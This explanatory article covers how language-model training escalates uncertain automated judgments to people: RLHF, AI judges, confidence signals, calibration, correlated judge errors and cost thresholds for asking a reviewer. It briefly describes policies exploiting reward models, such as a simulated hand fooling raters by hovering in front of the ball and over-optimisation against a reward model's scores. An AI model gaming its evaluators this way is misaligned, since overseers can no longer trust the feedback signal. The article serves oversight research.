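# Minimal human feedback as an escalation step in the oversight of language models

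## People in an automated feedback loop

Companies train large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. The model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then shape its behaviour with feedback. The model generates answers, an evaluator grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-graded answers more likely. People once did most of the grading, but other models now do much of it because they work faster and cost less, and people see only a small share of the cases. How well this works depends on which cases reach a person and whether the person's answer is better than the model's.

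### One training step

In one training step, the language model being trained, called the policy, might be asked to summarise a forum post. It generates two summaries, and an evaluator picks the better one. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal settings to make answers like the better one more probable, and the next step starts from the changed policy.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people evaluate the model's behaviour only indirectly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the basic pattern, using Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. Its system ran three processes in parallel. The policy acted, and a standard algorithm updated it to collect as much predicted reward as possible. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred.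 A second network, the reward model, learned from those choices to predict contractors' preferences and scored the policy's behaviour.

A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives two answers the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a contractor answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

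The method saved a lot of labour because people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers trained several reward models and sent people the pairs on which those models disagreed most. The idea of asking a person where the automated evaluator is uncertain therefore goes back to this first system, although on some tasks choosing pairs this way made the results worse.

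### From human labels to AI labels

RLHF for language models typically uses tens of thousands of human comparisons, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), and each comparison requires a person to read two answers. The paper describes a method from the AI company Anthropic that replaces all human labels of harmfulness with a short list of principles, which people write and models apply.

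Constitutional AI has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer. The researchers instruct it to criticise its answer under one of 16 principles, picked at random, and then to rewrite it. They train a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model generates two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate "feedback model" is given a multiple-choice question about them, such as which is less harmful. The probabilities it assigns to (A) and (B) become the label. A reward model learns from these labels, and the remaining training follows RLHF.

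People remained involved at several stages. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied more than two fifths of the total. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts. To test the method, Bai and colleagues collected more than 18,000 further comparisons from crowdworkers. The researchers also chose the principles, in what they describe as a fairly ad hoc way, and say a wider group should redo them.

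In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), models replace the human labellers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared this directly with using human labels. They gave an ordinary language model a text with two candidate answers and took its probabilities of outputting "1" or "2" as its preference. Because the preference depended partly on which answer came first, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

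People then judged the finished policies. They preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the human-feedback policy's summaries 73% of the time, a difference that was not significant. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback policy's. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. These results are good evidence for tasks such as summarizing forum posts, where both crowdworkers and language models can grade the output fairly well, but they are little evidence for tasks where one of them grades poorly.

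Lee and colleagues also tried mixing human and AI labels and got no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other set-ups might do better. Their result suggests that simply pooling the two kinds of label wastes the human ones, which is a reason to care about which cases people see.

Developers have since come to rely even less on human labellers. In mathematics and programming, they often replace preference labels with a program that tests the code or compares the answer with a known solution, and they use the result as the reward. Elsewhere they rely on an AI judge, a language model prompted or trained to evaluate another model's output. Lambert (2025), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how these judges started as a cheap source of preference labels, became general tools for evaluation, and more recently began scoring answers against written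 rubrics during training. Both methods have weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle or exploitable.

### Too many outputs, and outputs too difficult to judge

One obstacle to having people grade everything is volume. The reinforcement learning runs in *Constitutional AI* used about 965,000 additional model-written prompts. Someone who spent one minute grading a single answer to each would need some 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work. The problem is worse when only a few people are qualified to grade. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models to write short stories and plans for research experiments. Training directly on an expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded samples, which was practical only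 because a stronger language model took the expert's place.

The other obstacle is difficulty. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, gives the example of a simulated hand meant to grasp a ball. The AI learned to hold the hand in front of the ball, which looked like grasping to the people giving feedback. More raters would not have helped, because they would all have had the same misleading view. A long legal contract combines the two obstacles. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe, describes a hypothetical contract of several thousand pages that would take even expert lawyers a very long time to check. A second AI could point to a few suspect lines, which a lawyer could judge quickly.

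Researchers use "scalable oversight" for two different problems, which causes some confusion. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the two definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to make effective use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at the task in question. Some authors call work on the second problem "amplified oversight" because, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to *Human-AI Complementarity*, "scalable" can also refer to covering a large number of inputs. Google DeepMind's plan for amplified oversight is that a person's feedback should be as good as if that person understood all the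 AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists several proposed methods, including AI critics that point out flaws and debates between two AIs in front of a judge.

Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of work to oversee will overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. They cite evidence from AI research, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also state that no frontier laboratory has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. That claim depends on what counts as scalable oversight. BlueDot notes that Anthropic trains Claude with Constitutional AI, but calls it arguable whether that method counts.

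Asking people about fewer cases helps with the volume of outputs to review, but it does much less to help with outputs that are difficult to judge. A reviewer who can't judge an output will still label it, and the training algorithm will treat that label like any other.

### The order of evaluators

Escalation means passing a case, or a decision about the training run, from an automated evaluator to a person. Before that happens the case has usually gone through cheaper evaluators. From cheapest to most expensive, the usual order is:

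1. a programmatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer;
2. a reward model, which gives a quick score;
3. a stronger AI judge, which may write out its reasoning before the verdict;
4. a lay rater, often a crowdworker;
5. an expert in the subject.

Few systems have all five. Lee and colleagues, for instance, also tried a version without a reward model, in which a language model rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Some papers use "escalate" for a handover from one AI judge to another, with no person involved. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a chain of such judges. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheap judge decides the cases where its confidence is high, and a stronger, more expensive one decides the rest.

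*StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark for olympiad-level problem solving, shows why one evaluator is seldom enough. A rule-based program checks each answer first, and an AI judge reviews those the program rejects. Out of 6,720 answers, the program accepted 739 and the judge accepted another 1,753, many of them written in a different algebraic form or with different names for the units. If the judge's verdicts are right, the program alone would have found only about 30% of the correct answers. *StudyBench* nevertheless used only the program as a training reward and kept the judge for the leaderboard, on the grounds that a reward that misses many correct answers is safer than one that might accept wrong ones.

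Google DeepMind's plan describes the reverse arrangement for monitoring models in use. A lightweight filter should flag nearly every dangerous action, even if it raises many false alarms, and more precise evaluators then examine what it flagged. In both designs, the decisions that get no further review have to be reliable. These are the program's acceptances in *StudyBench* and the filter's "harmless" verdicts in monitoring.

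The list is ordered by price, which may not match the order of accuracy. Jain and colleagues built an AI rater for factual claims that was more accurate overall than their crowdworkers, but less accurate than them on the claims where its confidence was low. Sending every claim to the crowdworkers would have cost more and made the results worse.

### Three occasions for asking a person

The most familiar reason to escalate a case to a person is that the automated rater is unsure. Jain and colleagues ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority to estimate the probability that the verdict was right. For the 280 of 1,918 sentences where this share was 62% or lower, they used the crowdworkers' verdict instead. Such a rule can't catch mistakes that the rater makes with high confidence, because no person reviews them.

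People can also step in during a pause in the training run to judge whether the reward model's scores as a whole are still worth following. Ye and Benton trained a policy against a cheap reward model and regularly compared its scores with fresh expert grades. When the expert's grades fell, a sign of over-optimisation (rising scores with falling true quality), they stopped training, collected written feedback and updated the reward model. Their expert was again a stand-in, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, so they counted the expert gradings saved and did not measure human hours.

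The third occasion is a random audit, in which people check a sample of verdicts regardless of how confident the AI judge was. For *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, experts reviewed a random 20% of an AI judge's verdicts on each model. That came to 11,400 cases, so even a random audit can require a lot of expert reading.

### What people still supply

Even when people label almost nothing, they have to say what counts as good. The 16 principles of *Constitutional AI* are an extreme example. Kwon's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Scaling human feedback*, takes a similar approach. Users state an objective in words or through a few examples, and a language model expands it into detailed feedback. Where the objective is unclear, an algorithm asks the user further questions.

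People also supply the labels that developers use to calibrate the judge, that is, to check whether verdicts given with, say, 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Accounts of labour saved tend to omit this work. Jain and colleagues could choose 62% as the cut-off for deciding which sentences needed a person because they already had trusted labels for all 1,918 sentences, and 475 crowdworkers had also rated the whole set. Developers can use fewer labels, but the results are less certain. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that with about 100 labels, a cautious estimate of how its two-judge chain compares with the stronger judge alone is several percentage points below the measured figure.

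A human verdict on an escalated case can replace the automated one, as it did for Jain and colleagues, or it can go into the reward model's training data and affect how the model scores later answers. Both these verdicts and the calibration labels eventually go out of date. A reward model learns from the answers of an early policy, and as training changes the policy, its new answers look less and less like those. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale", and the usual remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers.

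## Signals that an automated verdict may be wrong

To escalate the right cases, a developer needs a score for each verdict that tends to be low when the verdict is wrong. Nobody yet knows which verdicts are wrong, so the score has to come from the evaluator itself. It can be based on the evaluator's output, on repeated runs, or on how closely the case resembles the evaluator's training data.

### Asking an AI judge once, or twenty times

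The easiest signal to obtain is the model's stated confidence. The prompt asks for a verdict and a number from 0 to 100, and the developer uses the number without adjustment. That number can be much too high. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of legal questions, the language model GPT-6 Luna had to pick the right legal rule from a list, or abstain if the list didn't contain it. When the list didn't contain the right rule, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91%. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 29 percentage points, compared with 7 and 8 for two models built to output probabilities instead of text.

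A developer can also use the probability that the judge assigned to the word or letter of its verdict, as Lee and colleagues did for their preference labels. Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that even when they do, the values exceed 0.999 if the judge has to answer in a structured format, so they barely distinguish sure verdicts from doubtful ones. On three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, the probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

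A developer can run the judge repeatedly instead of relying on a single number. Suppose a developer runs a judge 20 times to find the first wrong step in a proof. The judge picks step 4 in 13 runs, finds no error in four, picks step 2 in two and picks step 6 in one. The verdict is step 4, and the agreement is 13/20, or 65%.

Entropy uses the other seven runs as well. The developer first groups the answers by meaning, since "step 4" and "the fourth line drops a minus sign" are the same verdict. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), two answers count as equivalent if each implies the other, and GPT-4.1 does the checking. Each group's share of the runs, $p_k$, then goes into the formula for semantic entropy, given here as in *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models:

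$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

With shares of 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.28 + 0.32 + 0.23 + 0.15 = 0.98. It would be 0 if all 20 runs agreed and about 3.0 if each gave a different answer. If the seven dissenting runs had all found no error, agreement would still be 65%, but entropy would drop to 0.65 because the runs would be split between two answers instead of four. For a choice between A and B, entropy adds no information, since the majority's share already determines it.

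Sampling requires 20 runs instead of one. It measures only how consistent the judge is, so a judge that makes the same mistake 20 times gets 100% agreement and zero entropy.

### Signals from a reward model

A reward model outputs a score without estimating how reliable that score is, so the usual signal is the margin between the scores of two answers, $m = r(A) - r(B)$. In the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, the probability that a person prefers A depends only on this margin and equals $1/(1 + e^{-m})$. A margin of 0.2 means a 55% chance that a person prefers A, and a margin of 3 means 95%. The closer the margin is to zero, the stronger the case for escalation. But the formula turns any margin into a probability, even if the reward model was never trained on that kind of text. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, therefore describes the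 margin as a measure of uncertainty about the preference but not about the reward itself.

An ensemble of reward models, like the one Christiano and colleagues used, is meant to supply the missing part. Its members differ in their random starting values and sometimes in their samples of the data. The average of their $K$ scores serves as the reward, and the standard deviation serves as the uncertainty:

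$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

Raw scores can exaggerate disagreement between reward models. One model may score two answers 5 and 4, while another scores them 1 and 0, yet both prefer the first answer by one point. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) therefore also compares the models' margins, the differences between their scores for two answers, which cancels out such constant offsets. Its ten reward models, trained under identical conditions, still disagreed about which answer was better, though much less on reasoning tasks than on others.

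In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that disagreement within an ensemble of small models was a poor guide to the ensemble's mistakes. They trained a separate model on all their human comparisons of summaries, treated its predictions as the truth, and checked whether the ensemble disagreed most where its predictions were furthest from that model's. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, even though the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated on real human labels. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained language model.

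Later comparisons have not settled which method of estimating uncertainty to use. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that ensembles and several alternatives generally did better than using no uncertainty estimate, but not consistently across datasets. In *RewardUQ*, the model's size and initialization mattered most.

The remaining signal is distance from the training data. A reward model turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and the developer measures how far a new case's representation is from those of the training cases. This needs only one model and one run.

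### Calibrated confidence can still be useless

A signal can be well calibrated, and it can separately rank well, meaning that wrong verdicts get lower confidence than right ones. Only ranking matters for choosing which cases to escalate first, while calibration lets the developer estimate how many errors to expect among the rest.

The Brier score measures the quality of the probabilities. For $n$ verdicts with confidence $c_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, it is

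$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a confidence signal ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the signal does no better than chance. The Qwen3.5 probabilities in *VERDI* scored between 0.32 and 0.49, so escalating the least confident verdicts would have been worse than escalating at random.

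Suppose two judges are each right on 80 of 100 cases. The first always reports 80% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. The second reports 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. It is badly overconfident and its Brier score is slightly worse, at 0.18, but its AUROC is 1, and a developer who escalated every verdict below 97% would catch every error. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, refuse to choose between methods on calibration error alone because a constant guess like the first judge's can score perfectly on it.

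Recalibration fixes the second judge but not the first. It uses labelled cases to learn a map from reported confidence to observed accuracy. Isotonic regression, a common method, finds the best-fitting map in which accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Suppose a judge is right on 50% of its verdicts at confidence 0.6, 70% at 0.7, 60% at 0.8 and 85% at 0.9, with equally many verdicts at each level. Accuracy falls between 0.7 and 0.8, so the method merges those two groups and assigns both their combined accuracy of 65%. The recalibrated values are 0.50, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.85.

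Recalibrating confidence with a map that never decreases cannot move a wrong verdict from above a right one to below it. If the map always rises, AUROC stays exactly the same because the order of the verdicts doesn't change, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Isotonic regression can shift AUROC a little by creating ties. In their main experiment, eight small open judges had an average calibration error of 0.393 and an AUROC of 0.611. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every confidence by one fitted constant, cut the error to 0.254 using 16 labels from the new task, but AUROC was still 0.611, not far above chance.

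The same experiment shows that calibration depends on both the judge and the task. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling, a similar two-parameter method, on one task and applied it to another, it worsened the Brier score in 34% of transfers. Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the target task did so in 9%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports a comparable result for a stronger judge, whose probabilities improved with temperature scaling on a held-out factuality benchmark but worsened on two preference benchmarks, even though each benchmark had its own fitted constant. A developer who recalibrates a judge therefore has to check the result on fresh labels from the task the judge will be used for.

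### Referring uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest test of one of these signals inside a training run. When a small reward model is uncertain, the system refers the case to a large language model, DeepSeek-R1. No person judges any of the referred cases, and the paper mentions human annotators only as a possible extension.

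Their reward model reads a prompt with two answers and outputs a single number, the predicted difference in reward. Xu and colleagues built it from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained it on 6,766 human preference pairs. To estimate uncertainty, they used a distance method called SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process). It passes the model's internal representation of a pair through a fixed set of random functions to get a list of features, $\phi$. After training, one more pass over the training pairs produces a matrix $\Sigma$, which records how well those pairs cover each direction in the space of features. For a new pair, the uncertainty is

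$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant, set to 10. A pair that resembles the training data has a $u$ close to 1, and $u$ grows as the pair moves into directions the data barely covered. The model also divides its predicted reward difference by $u$, which pulls predictions on unfamiliar pairs towards 50–50.

If $u$ is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 gets the prompt, both answers and six criteria such as correctness and safety. It reasons in writing, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. The system converts this verdict into a reward difference of 2, −2 or 0, which replaces the reward model's prediction for that pair. During training, the policy writes four answers to each prompt, and each answer's learning signal is its average reward difference from the other three. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts therefore affect the policy immediately, but Xu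 and colleagues did not use them to retrain the reward model.

For comparison, they sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on two benchmarks with known answers.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs referred | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
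| | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| | all | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| | all | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RM-Bench, referring a random 44% of the pairs captured about 45% of the possible gain, while referring the most uncertain pairs captured 69%. With only 2% of pairs referred, the advantage over random referral was small, at 0.2 points on RM-Bench and 0.8 on RewardBench.

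DeepSeek-R1 took longer per call on uncertain pairs than on random ones, presumably because the uncertain pairs were harder. On RewardBench, referring 24% of pairs took 540 seconds when the pairs were uncertain and 361 seconds when they were random. Even so, referring uncertain pairs reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random referral needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

The effect on the trained policies is less certain. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests where another model compares the policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4, the policy trained without referral won 28.1% of the time. Referring the most uncertain 18% of pairs raised this to 29.8%, against 28.5% for about the same number of random pairs. The reported confidence intervals extend about two points either way, enough to cover these differences. Referring a random 6% of pairs gave 26.5%, worse than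 no referral. There is no obvious reason why good verdicts on random pairs would hurt, so some of the variation is probably noise. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the policy trained with 6% random referral tied for the best average score.

The benchmark accuracies show that distance from the training data identifies pairs whose verdicts a better evaluator can correct. People could correct them too only if they judged those pairs better than the reward model does. They would also have to work quickly, because Xu and colleagues referred between 92 and 276 of the 1,536 pairs in each training batch to a service that handled 200 requests a minute.

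### Confident errors and shared errors

A rule that escalates only low-confidence verdicts misses errors made with high confidence, which are common even among strong judges. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6's confidence was at least 0.9 in 41% of its errors on RewardBench and 25% on JudgeBench, a harder set. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 53% and 68%. They were lower for JEV, the paper's cheap judge, at 21% and 12%.

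Some apparent confident errors are mistakes in the answer key. A team member who couldn't see the labels or the judges' outputs rechecked disputed items among 240 answers from a factuality benchmark. Only 4 of GPT-6's 32 apparent errors remained after the corrections. Confident errors are a real problem on other tasks, though. When three judges checked general prose for false claims without a reference text, they agreed with the human labels only 54–56% of the time. Their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96, and the AUROC of JEV's confidence was 0.498, about chance.

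An obvious remedy is a second judge, with escalation whenever the two disagree. It works only as far as their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between judges' errors on preference pairs and converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The votes of ten judges with an average error correlation $\bar\rho$ of 0.21 carry about as much information about the average error rate as those of 3.5 independent judges. This figure doesn't predict how often the majority is right. The correlation was much higher among the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, each reached 91–93% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

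A second judge from another company may not help much. The evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, while Hossain and colleagues found frontier judges about as correlated across companies as within one. Pairing frontier judges with weaker open ones lowered the correlation to 0.07, but majority votes were right slightly less often with a mixed panel of eleven (91.5%) than with the three frontier judges alone (93.3%). A different kind of judge can also repeat the first one's errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models that write out answers repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors.

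These studies compare judges with each other. In training, errors shared by the judge and the policy are more worrying. Both are language models and may come from the same base model. If both have learned the same false claim, the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. All 20 sampled verdicts agree, the margin is wide, and training makes the policy more likely to repeat the claim.

An ensemble of reward models has a similar weakness when a policy is trained against it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that a policy can exploit the average score if just one member overrates an answer. Using the lowest score instead protects against this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. If they all overrate it, the lowest score gives no protection, and there is also no reason to expect their scores to diverge.

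### Signals that decay during training

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, and so do the margins computed from it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why more comparisons of the starting policy's answers wouldn't fix this. A reward model only approximates human preferences, and training finds the approximation that best fits those answers. Once the policy changes, a different approximation would fit best, and even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy can't reveal which one.

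Agnihotri and Kapoor ran one of the few tests of whether an AI judge's confidence becomes less reliable as a model trains against it. They used a 27-billion-parameter judge to train a small policy on mathematics problems and compared the judge's confidence with the answer key throughout. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average calibration error was 0.074, and they saw no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge. But the judge was overconfident on the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed before training. It gave answers to these problems an average 28% chance of being correct, and 17% were. Such overconfidence is a serious problem for escalation because human review would be most useful on hard problems. Both researchers work for the company that built the judge, and 100 steps is a short run.

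Distance from the training data should remain more reliable, because it is designed to rise when the policy produces something unfamiliar. However, a fixed threshold would send more and more cases for review as training goes on. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during the run to keep the number of requests within a limit, but some unfamiliar cases then go through without review.

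### Missing knowledge and divided opinion

A judge's confidence can be low because it can't determine the right answer or because people's preferences differ. If it can't determine whether a proof is valid, a stronger model, a longer chain of reasoning or an expert could settle the question. But if 60 out of 100 readers prefer a short summary and 40 prefer a detailed one, a perfectly informed judge should report 60% confidence in the short one. More compute wouldn't change that number, and asking one reader at random would produce a label that contradicts the majority 40% of the time.

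Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more information could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain. A single confidence score mixes the two, but an ensemble can in principle separate them. If every member gives answer A a 60% chance, their agreement suggests that opinion is divided. If half of them give it 95% and the other half 25%, the average is still 60%, but at least half of the members must be wrong. The weak correlations in Gleave and Irving's study are a reason not to trust this separation too far. Gleave and Irving also found that the noise in human preferences varied greatly between pairs of summaries and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty.

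Xu and colleagues used this distinction to choose which pairs to send to a stronger judge. A small predicted reward difference on a familiar pair suggests a close call between two answers, and they expected little benefit from referring such pairs. They instead referred pairs with a high $u$, where the reward model lacked relevant training data. The same reasoning applies to escalation to people, except that close calls may still deserve human attention when people could legitimately disagree. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) distinguishes tasks with a correct answer, where low confidence flags a likely error, from preference tasks, where it can preserve a legitimate range of views. To learn about that range, a developer has to ask several people and record how they split, and then someone has to decide whose preferences the policy should follow.

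## The rule for when to ask a person

A developer can use a confidence score to rank verdicts from least to most certain, but still has to decide how uncertain a verdict must be before a person reviews it. That threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, how much the person's time costs and how often that person would get the case right.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an AI judge has a probability $p$ of being right about a particular case, and the available reviewer has a probability $q$. A wrong verdict costs $L$, whoever makes it, and asking the reviewer costs $c$. If the judge decides, the expected cost is $(1-p)L$. If the reviewer decides, it is $c + (1-q)L$. Asking is cheaper when

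$$c + (1-q)L < (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q - p > \frac{c}{L}$$

Say a wrong verdict costs $L = 40$ dollars and a review costs $c = 4$. Then $c/L$ is 0.10, so a review is worthwhile only if the reviewer's chance of being right is more than ten percentage points higher than the judge's. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time should get the case when $p$, the judge's chance of being right, is below 0.70. At $p = 0.65$, relying on the judge costs 14 dollars on average, and asking the reviewer costs 12, including the fee. At $p = 0.75$, relying on the judge costs 10 dollars, and asking the reviewer still costs 12.

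If the reviewer is right only 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.50. When a calibrated judge chooses between two answers, its confidence in its choice is never below 0.50, because it would otherwise choose the other answer. So it never sends a case to this reviewer, even when it is close to guessing. If the reviewer worked for free, the threshold would rise only to 0.60.

Both probabilities refer to the individual case. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time overall may do much worse on the cases the judge finds hard, and a developer who uses the overall figure will then ask too often. The cost of an error also varies. If a wrong verdict about a drug dose costs 400 dollars instead of 40, the same reviewer should see every case with $p$ below 0.79.

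In training, $L$ is usually a guess. One wrong label among 100,000 may do almost no damage, but a mistake that the judge repeats on every similar case can train the policy to behave badly. The rule also leaves out any later use of the reviewer's answer. If the answer is added to the judge's training data and improves other verdicts, the rule undervalues the review.

### Where the rule comes from

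The oldest version of this rule is the reject option. Chow (1957) studied machines that recognise characters and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rejection rule and how errors fall as rejections rise. In the usual modern form, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a fixed loss $d$, and the machine answers only if its confidence is above $1 - d$.

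*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With $d = 0.2$, confidences of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A developer therefore needs the judge to be well calibrated only near the threshold.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that with two classes, $d$ has to be below 0.5, because otherwise always answering would give a lower expected loss. Chow's rule has no term for the reviewer's mistakes, but $d$ can include them. In units of $L$, the expected loss from asking is then $c/L + (1 - q)$. For the 60% reviewer above, this is 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50, the point where rejection stops being worthwhile. The survey also warns that the rule is unsuitable when confidence is only an estimate, as it always is with AI judges.

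In selective prediction, the developer sets a maximum error rate instead of specifying how bad an error is compared with asking a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where nobody can sensibly say how much worse a crash is than a handover. The maximum applies to the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases the system decides itself. The developer then looks for the threshold that keeps within this maximum and has the highest coverage, meaning the share of cases the system decides. Plotting selective risk against coverage shows the combination each threshold would give.

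Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With a 1% limit on errors, their classifier classified 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it classified 96%. The trade-off depends heavily on the confidence signal. On the harder ImageNet photographs, when 60% of the images were classified, the error rate was 10% with one signal and more than 20% with another.

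A developer can also fix the coverage and minimise the errors. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this when the main constraint is how fast people can process the rejected cases. A team that can review 200 cases a day would take the 200 where review is expected to help most. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats the two formulations as alternative ways to use the same trade-off.

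A low selective risk doesn't guarantee that the whole system is accurate, because selective risk excludes the rejected cases. If the reviewers are worse than the judge on those cases, passing them on makes the overall result worse even when the selective risk is very low.

Learning to defer fixes this by including the person in the model. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier together with a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert answers. They count the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the rest. The total is lowest when the rejector hands over every case where the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Their framework also allows a penalty for each question, which gives the cost rule above.

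To estimate $q$ for each case, the system needs records of the expert's decisions on similar cases. One could train the classifier first, then train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. In their constructed example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups. A classifier trained on both groups does badly on both, while one trained jointly with the rejector can focus on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. But this classifier depends on that expert and would need retraining if someone with different strengths took over.

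*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the choice to several experts, which may be people or models, each with its own accuracy and cost. This setting is closer to language-model training.

### A threshold with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, July 2024) applied selective prediction to AI judges that compare two answers. The user picks a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and the method looks for a confidence threshold that meets it.

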